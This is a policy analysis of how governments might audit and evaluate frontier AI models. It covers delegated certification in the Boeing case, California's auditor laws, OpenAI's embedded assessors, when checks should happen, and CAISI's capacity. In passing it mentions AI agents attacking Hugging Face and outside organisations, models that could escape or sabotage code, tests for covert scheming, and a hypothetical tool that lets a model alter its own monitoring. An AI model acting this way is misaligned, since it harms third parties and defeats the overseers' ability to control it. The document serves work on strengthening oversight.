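The FAA has too few staff to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing selected and paid the employees who did this for the 737 MAX.

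The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but important FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

Congressional investigators later obtained a 2016 survey by Boeing of its employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. Of those who replied, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees had more reason to please the company than an outside auditor does, because Boeing controlled their careers.

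Delegation wasn't the only cause. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and government examiners can be deceived too. But an agency that delegates most of the detailed work may lose the knowledge it needs to notice that something is missing. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the delegated work, and made companies liable to penalties for interfering with it.

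An AI regulator that relies on a developer's own staff would need similar protections. It would also need to decide for itself when a change is important enough to examine directly. For example, Heron's developer might describe a new tool as a minor convenience even though it lets the model change its own monitoring software.

### Which audits governments should do themselves

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine systems of inspection and audit, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work when the possible harm was severe or poorly understood, the checks were costly and the information was sensitive. Private auditors did more when there were many companies or products to check, as with radio equipment.

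Stein and colleagues use this pattern to divide the work for AI. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, would test for critical risks when the tests need sensitive information or deep access to the model. One example is a test of whether Heron could help with a weapon when its safeguards are off. Private auditors would examine a company's governance and most of its security, areas where other industries already have established methods. They could also run standard tests that need no more access than a customer has. Public bodies would accredit the private auditors and set standards for them.

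This division is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Stein and colleagues studied who does the work in each industry but did not measure which arrangement works best. They had only nine cases, and some of their measures were rough, such as using the number of Google News results to gauge public concern. They also place aircraft certification among the systems with the most government involvement, even though Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

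Their argument also depends on public bodies being independent, which is harder to assume of CAISI since its officials began reporting informally to the White House. Appointed experts could be somewhat independent of both the government and the developer, but Stein and colleagues warn that many publicly appointed auditors in other industries have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also work as consultants. Full public testing would need a much larger staff, possibly hundreds of people in a country the size of the United States.

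### California's registers and licences

California was the first American state to regulate who may audit AI, according to Mondaq. Governor Newsom signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires developers to hire an auditor.

AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, and from 1 January 2029 only those on it may audit the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. To register, auditors must describe their services, qualifications and procedures. They may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to affect their objectivity. An audit firm may not assign anyone who was responsible for the matter being audited at the developer in the past 12 months. The firm must keep its reports and supporting documents for ten years, which would let an investigator re-examine an old audit after an incident. The state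 can remove auditors from the register if they break the rules.

SB 813 creates a more demanding, voluntary status for "independent verification organisations". These organisations must show they have the expertise to assess AI risks, and must report each year on their methods and on any funding that could affect their independence. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, would have set up a commission to write minimum and advanced standards for audits.

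On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to speed up the implementation of both laws. They must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that he also asked for advice on whether developers should have to allow verification organisations on their premises and let them check safety frameworks and risk reports.

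Former White House official Jason Goldman and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich made their recommendations on 18 November. According to the governor's account, published by Random Lengths News, they recommend that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. CalMatters reports that the state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or skill. The experts also suggest that the state consider assigning the auditors itself.

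| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | How an auditor can lose the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | The developer | The developer | Removal from the register |
| SB 813 | The developer | The developer | Loss of the voluntary status |
| November recommendations | Possibly the state | The developer, with a surcharge | Loss of a licence |
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central fund | Loss of certificate; inaccurate auditors also earned less |

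The two Californian laws let developers choose and pay their auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The ban on conflicts may catch an auditor who already has a job offer from a developer, but probably not one who hopes for one. The power to investigate alleged violations helps only after someone suspects the auditor. Random repeat checks would find false reports that nobody had complained about.

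Having the state assign auditors would deal more directly with the conflict of interest, but it would also let officials favour or punish a company. A governor could send the strictest auditor to a developer that had criticised him. Choosing among qualified auditors by public lottery would make that difficult.

The experts would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service, through a surcharge on audit fees. This could discourage thorough audits. With a 10% surcharge, a developer would pay an extra $300,000 for a $3 million audit, but only $100,000 for a $1 million audit. A charge based on developers' revenue would raise the money without making thorough audits more expensive.

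The experts considered only catastrophic risk. None of these recommendations is law, but legislators could introduce bills once they returned to Sacramento on 7 December.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside a developer for weeks or months and can see some of its internal systems. In September Anthropic promised to admit such assessors, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same, with "employee-like access".

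OpenAI had already tried a small version in the exercise from 21 July to 11 August that exposed weaknesses in its monitoring of internal agents. The researchers from METR and Redwood could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that they used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose what it removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the repairs.

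On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI approves the employees whom Apollo may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that uses rewards | The first assessment covers only that run |
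| Transluce, a research lab | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, a research lab | What happens inside models during training | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will send six people for four months. Transluce will have six weeks at first, and hopes to return for about eight more in early 2027. Depending on the task, assessors may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, test results and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is far more than an ordinary customer sees, and it lets assessors answer some questions they couldn't answer by testing a model before release. Apollo, for example, can examine whether training rewarded a model for deception.

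OpenAI can still withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons, or to protect intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may find that promise hard to check, because it would have to judge OpenAI's reason for withholding a document without having read the document.

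The limits on interviews are more troubling. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI decides who is approved. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An unapproved engineer who wanted to tell the assessors that her manager had hidden a failed test would therefore have to reveal herself to the company first. California's SB 53 might not protect her, because it doesn't cover reports to outside assessors.

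Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI blogger thezvi, describes these terms. Suppose an approved engineer says that monitoring was off for nine days. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. If it can't see those logs and OpenAI won't confirm the claim, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule may prevent Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate account out of the report.

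Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and that its terms vary widely between assessors. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon.

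OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can seek confirmation of what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The terms have improved in one respect since the summer, because Apollo may now explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Developers legitimately worry that assessors could take secrets to a rival. That can justify company devices, supervised rooms and limits on copying. It is a weaker reason to let the developer choose the witnesses, since an assessor under the same confidentiality rules could hear from someone else without taking away more secrets.

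The programme also leaves out an important part of an audit, since none of the four assessors will mainly check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi notes. Goodfire's role is closer to technical help than to independent scrutiny, and thezvi compares it to contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but the possibility of a similar offer could influence other assessors.

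Apollo calls its own agreement an ambitious first step, but says that independent assessment ultimately requires the same access as an employee, including to records a developer might prefer to hide (TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*). In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators similarly asked developers to admit several evaluation groups, give each the same access as the company's own safety staff, and leave the evaluators in full control of what they publish. A law could require all this and still keep the company devices and supervised rooms. It could let assessors choose whom to interview and which records to sample, and have a regulator or judge settle disputes about secrecy.

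## When checks should happen and in what order duties should begin

An evaluator with full access and no conflict of interest can still arrive too late. If she first sees Heron a month before its public release, the developer's staff may already have been using it for half a year. Lawmakers have to decide when in a model's life to require checks. They also have to decide which duties to impose first, because nobody can build a whole regime at once.

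### Five points at which to check a model

| Checkpoint | Dangers it can catch | What it misses | Cost in delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Poor security, no plan for stopping the run | What the finished model can do | High if chips stand idle, low if the developer files its plan early |
| Before internal deployment | Dangerous abilities, a model that might sabotage or escape | Misuse by the public | Staff keep working with an older model |
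| Before public release | Weak safeguards against misuse | Harm during internal use | Customers wait for days or weeks |
| After a major update | New tools, weaker filters | Small changes that add up | Short, but frequent |
| At fixed intervals | Lapses in security and governance | Models that come out between visits | Almost none |

A check before training has to examine the developer's plan, because there is no model to test yet. An official could ask how the developer will protect Heron's weights, what it expects Heron to be able to do, and what result would make it pause the run. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have imposed safety duties before training began, but SB 53 concentrates on the deployment stage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

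Waiting at this point can be expensive. If Heron's developer owns $10 billion of chips that last five years, each idle day wastes about $5.5 million, and a 30-day review would cost about $164 million. The developer could avoid most of this by filing its plan two months ahead, while the chips finish other work. A duty to file a plan is also easier to defend than a duty to wait for permission, because forecasts of a model's abilities are often wrong.

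Just before public release is the natural time to test safeguards, because the filters and usage limits are nearly final. It is also the last chance to stop a developer from publishing weights that nobody can recall. The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that David Sacks and other White House advisers have warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. The length of the delay depends on when testing starts. If Heron will lead its rivals for only four months, a 30-day review that begins when Heron is finished uses up a quarter of that time. If the evaluators begin with a copy from late in training, they may need only a week with the final version.

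It is difficult to decide which updates should require new checks. California and Illinois require a new transparency report for a substantially modified model, and Vietnam's AI law requires testing of high-risk systems again after significant changes, according to the law firm Cooley. OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds for retesting. A sensible threshold would count new tools and removed safeguards as well as higher scores. Developers should also compare each version with the last one that evaluators fully examined. Suppose a rise of 10 percentage points on a hacking test triggers a review, and Heron gains three points in each update. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, the updates never trigger a review, even though Heron has gained 12 points after four of them.

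Reviews at fixed intervals don't delay anyone, but they can be slow to find a problem. If a fault can appear at any time and an auditor visits once a year, the fault will last six months on average before the auditor can notice it. With quarterly visits, the average falls to six weeks.

### Harm before release

A rule tied to public release doesn't address risks that arise earlier. Before any customer has used Heron, thieves can steal its weights, and the model can escape from a test or sabotage the company's code. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check on the public version wouldn't have covered them.

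Suppose staff use Heron for four months before its release, and the public then uses it for eight. If a serious escape is equally likely in every month, a third of the risk comes before a check at release could reduce it. The share may be higher, since internal versions often have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems.

A release rule also gives developers a reason to keep models private. If Heron's developer must wait for a regulator before selling Heron but can use it internally without approval, the developer may use Heron for longer to build a successor. The public would then face a more capable model, and officials would have learned nothing in the meantime. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* asks Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risks of AI that does AI research. Even the OpenAI blueprint that Khan analyses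 accepts that evaluations triggered by deployment may not tell governments enough, and it proposes periodic outside assessments that would cover highly capable models in internal use.

Illinois comes closest to requiring an outside check at this stage. Cooley notes that a developer's framework must provide for a risk review before significant internal use, but the developer does the review itself. An outside evaluator could do it with less disruption than a pre-launch review would cause, because staff can keep using the older model while they wait.

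An internal-deployment check wouldn't prevent every early accident either. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of the models' abilities, and such a check requires that kind of test. Rules for running dangerous tests therefore have to apply from the first test.

The developer needn't wait for a full evaluation at each of these checkpoints. Suppose a full evaluation of Heron takes eight weeks, six for its abilities and two for its safeguards. If evaluators do all of it both before internal use and before release, the developer waits 16 weeks. If they test abilities before internal use and safeguards before release, it waits eight weeks, only two of them just before release. The evaluators would still need to repeat some ability tests if the developer trained Heron further in between.

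### Disclosure first or a veto first

A regime could start with disclosure, then add licensed auditors, then compulsory audits, and finally a power to block releases. Supporters of this order argue that each stage prepares for the next. Developers' reports show lawmakers which tests exist, and licensing creates a supply of auditors. Several years of audits then show which findings predict trouble, so officials have some idea how to recognize a dangerous model before they gain the power to block one.

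Khan makes a strong case that this order matters. She thinks the duties listed in OpenAI's blueprint form a sequence because they have unstated prerequisites. Congress could require published frameworks almost immediately, since developers already write them and SB 53 supplies a template. Whistleblower protection is similarly easy to copy. Compulsory audits need qualified auditors and common standards, which will take years to create, and several proposed evaluations depend on measurements that nobody has agreed on.

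She gives a discouraging example of how long it can take to define a term. In 2022 Congress passed a law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but by June 2026 officials still hadn't settled which incidents operators must report.

The weakness of the gradual order is that it's slow. If each stage needs two years, a regime that began with SB 53 in January 2026 would not give officials the power to block until 2032. Lawmakers also can't count on revising the early stages easily. Ziosi and colleagues support California's approach, but they expect the state's early choices to shape how it manages risks for years.

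Supporters of an early veto would give officials the power to block releases now and let them improve the standards as they use it. Sexton wants officials to be able to reverse a clearance because he regards it as an assessment rather than a scientific fact. Officials can correct a wrong decision to hold Heron back, which costs some weeks of sales, but nobody can undo the release of a model that helps someone start a pandemic.

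Supporters of an early veto can also cite the suspension of Fable 5 in June. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the current arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Supporters can argue that Congress need only connect an existing power to the tests.

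That is a good argument for a legal procedure but a weaker one for making every model wait for approval, because officials who don't know what to look for may refuse models arbitrarily or take far too long. Sexton himself notes that the FDA can take years to act. In June 2026 the agency approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years.

Officials need to know less to stop a model in an emergency than to approve one routinely. An official needs evidence of a particular danger to stop Heron in an emergency, such as proof that it is attacking outside computers, but she has to know that it is safe to approve it, which the tests can't yet establish for the worst risks. Congress could therefore create a narrow emergency power at the same time as disclosure duties, and introduce routine approval later. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would fit that plan.

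Congress could also remove state duties too soon. OpenAI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act would both override state laws on frontier safety. Khan warns that if Congress does this before the federal system works, it will remove the state laws with nothing useful in their place. A bill could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect.

### American drug law from 1938 to 1962

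In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people. The company hadn't tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. Officials could act against the elixir under the 1906 drug law only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

Congress responded in 1938 by making companies show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The law required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" rather than specific tests, so the FDA could demand better evidence as methods improved. But the agency had only 60 days to object, or 180 if it extended the period. If it didn't object in time, the company could sell the drug.

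In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was poor. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, and each time this restarted the 60-day review period. Reports of nerve damage worried her, and she then asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which eventually affected about 10,000 children worldwide.

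The company never received permission to sell thalidomide in the United States. But it had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors for what it described as research, and at least 17 American children were born with defects. The 1938 law controlled sales but placed few limits on what a company did with an unapproved drug.

In October 1962 Congress required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that new drugs work. It also tightened control over experiments on patients and ended the rule that let a drug go on sale if the FDA missed a deadline. The FDA then had to re-examine drugs it had cleared since 1938. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 31%) ineffective.

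Both sides of the AI dispute can use this history. The FDA had a veto for 24 years before Congress told it to require proof that drugs work, and it improved its methods during that time. Kelsey's caution also shows that a burden of proof can stop a product before anyone has identified its worst danger. But the veto followed a lighter law, and the FDA began with the relatively simple question of whether a drug was poisonous, which scientists could often answer with animal tests.

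An AI regulator could likewise begin with the dangers that evaluators measure best, such as hacking, and add deception and loss of control when the tests for them improve. The comparison is limited, because nobody would ask an AI regulator to check whether Heron is useful. It would be more helpful to distinguish between Heron's abilities, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and its behaviour when nobody is watching, because evaluators understand some of these better than others.

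### When the duties begin

| | Disclosure duties | Compulsory outside checks | Standards and evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 August 2025; models already on sale have until 2 August 2027 | The Code expects outside evaluation; the AI Office can test models from 2 August 2026 | The Code appeared about three weeks before the duties began |
| California | 1 January 2026 | None | Criteria for verification organisations due by 1 May 2027; auditors must register from 1 January 2029 |
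| New York | 1 January 2027 | None | A new state office can write further rules |
| Illinois | The Act starts on 1 January 2027, the framework duty on 1 January 2028 | Yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | No settled standard for the audits |

Illinois will require audits before anyone has agreed how to do them, and while the auditing profession hardly exists. California will make auditors register, but only a year later, according to Mondaq. Throughout 2028, a company could hire an auditor with no state licence for the work to do the Illinois audit. California's plan also doesn't guarantee that auditors will have customers.

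Illinois left about 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits. Cooley advises companies to prepare early because setting up governance that an auditor can examine can take a long time. The state could also use 2027 to prepare, by inviting two auditors to run trial audits of one willing developer separately, without penalties. If one finds nine former employees with access to the model weights and the other finds none, the state will learn that it needs a more precise standard before audit results have legal consequences.

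The European Code instead lets a developer proceed without an evaluator if it has genuinely searched and found none. This prevents a shortage of evaluators from halting every release, but it makes the duty weakest in the years when outsiders know least about the models.

### How much testing CAISI can do

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, also counts $5 million a year borrowed from a government technology fund, for a total of $15 million. The British institute is better funded and, by Transformer's count, has more than three times the staff.

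CAISI's roughly 40 evaluations would come to about 17 a year if they were spread evenly from the start of 2024 to May 2026. Some may have been much less thorough than a mandatory evaluation would have to be.

If a law covered 30 releases a year and each needed four evaluators for six weeks, the evaluations would take 720 person-weeks, or 16 full-time staff each working 45 weeks a year. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so the 16 would cost $5.6 million. That is more than half of CAISI's appropriation, and it doesn't include the cost of designing new tests.

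Updates and company audits would roughly double the work. If each of the 30 models has two major updates a year, and each update takes two evaluators two weeks, that adds 240 person-weeks. Auditing five developers, with six people spending 17 weeks on each, adds another 510. The total is 1,470 person-weeks, which would require about 33 staff and cost $11.4 million.

Averages also understate demand in the busiest weeks. Sixteen evaluators can examine four models at a time. If six developers each submit a model in the same fortnight, two must wait six weeks or accept a less thorough evaluation.

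Proposed budgets for CAISI vary widely. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, although the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million. The Institute for Progress puts the cost at $26 million for a basic version and $84 million for one that could do everything in the government's AI plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre at $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up.

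Even the larger estimates may be too low. The Institute for Progress assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, but OpenAI's models beat UK AISI's hardest practice network in the year they came out. Designing new tests is therefore a permanent cost. More money also won't solve every staffing problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director four days after he started.

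Khan suggests that funding should match the number of evaluations. At the costs above, a developer could pay about $190,000 for each model it submits to cover the evaluators' time. The budget would then grow with the number of releases, although CAISI would still need a reserve to hire people before the models arrive. Lawmakers could also require full evaluations only for models close to the frontier and a quick screening for the rest. If only 10 of the 30 releases are close to the frontier, the full evaluations would need five or six staff instead of 16.

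### What happens when a deadline passes

A legal deadline protects developers from endless reviews, but someone bears the risk when the regulator misses it. OpenAI's blueprint and the American AI Security Act would both let the developer go ahead in that case, as the 1938 drug law did.

Automatic release also rewards a developer for being slow. If Heron's developer takes three weeks to hand over the right version of the model, the evaluators lose half of a six-week review. The review period should therefore start when the evaluators have everything they need. It should pause if they discover that something is missing, and the regulator should have to give written reasons for the pause so that the regulator can't use the same excuse indefinitely.

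Automatic refusal has the opposite fault. An overworked or hostile official could keep Heron off the market by doing nothing and never have to defend a decision. Khan prefers a time-limited extension, which at least makes the regulator admit it is late.

The best default depends on whether the release can be reversed. If Heron stays on the developer's servers and the extension runs out, the developer could offer it to a limited group of customers under close monitoring while the evaluators finish. If the developer wants to publish the weights, it should have to wait longer, because a bad result that arrives a week after publication is nearly useless. The developer should also be able to ask a judge to order a decision.

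Regulators can also miss deadlines for writing standards. A statute could include a simple provisional standard that applies if the official one is late. Developers would then know their duties on the start date, and neither they nor regulators could put off the next stage indefinitely by arguing about definitions.

### What should trigger the next stage

Congress could tie the start of each new duty to events that show whether regulators are ready and whether the risk is growing. If it set fixed dates instead, a duty could begin before auditors are available or long after the danger appears.

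| Next stage | Sign that regulators are ready | Sign that the danger is growing |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audits | Two auditors who separately examine the same developer agree on the main facts | Outsiders learn by chance that a developer broke a published promise |
| Emergency power to stop a model | A published procedure exists and a judge can hear appeals | A developer's model crosses its highest danger threshold or attacks outsiders |
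| Routine approval before release | Evaluators find most planted faults and finish 90% of reviews on time for a year | A developer releases a model that evaluators advised it to hold back |

The danger signs for an emergency power appeared in 2026, when OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for hacking and agents from more than one company attacked outside organisations. The signs of readiness could soon follow, because a legislature can write a procedure and assign a judge much faster than it can train auditors. Routine approval is further away, because CAISI would first have to show that it can evaluate every covered model on time, and it currently publishes nothing that would let outsiders judge this.

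The number of reported incidents would make a poor trigger for the next stage of duties, because a developer could delay that stage by reporting fewer incidents. An auditor's sample of the developer's logs is harder to manipulate.

Developers also need to know when a trigger applies to them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the US government has long published its export-control thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods secret. Under an AI law, it could similarly publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review and keep the test questions classified. Someone other than the developer should decide whether a model has reached that level.

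If mandatory audits are to begin once auditors show signs of readiness, the law also needs a final date by which they must begin. Otherwise companies that oppose mandatory audits could refuse to take part in trials, then argue that the auditors are too inexperienced to start. If the auditors still aren't ready by that date, the law could start with the five largest developers and a narrow audit of facts, such as who can copy the weights, and add the harder judgments later.

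Triggers can also remove duties. If evaluators find nothing that developers had missed in three years of evaluations before internal deployment, and tests with planted faults show that they could have found such problems, the regulator could reduce those checks to a random sample and move the staff elsewhere.
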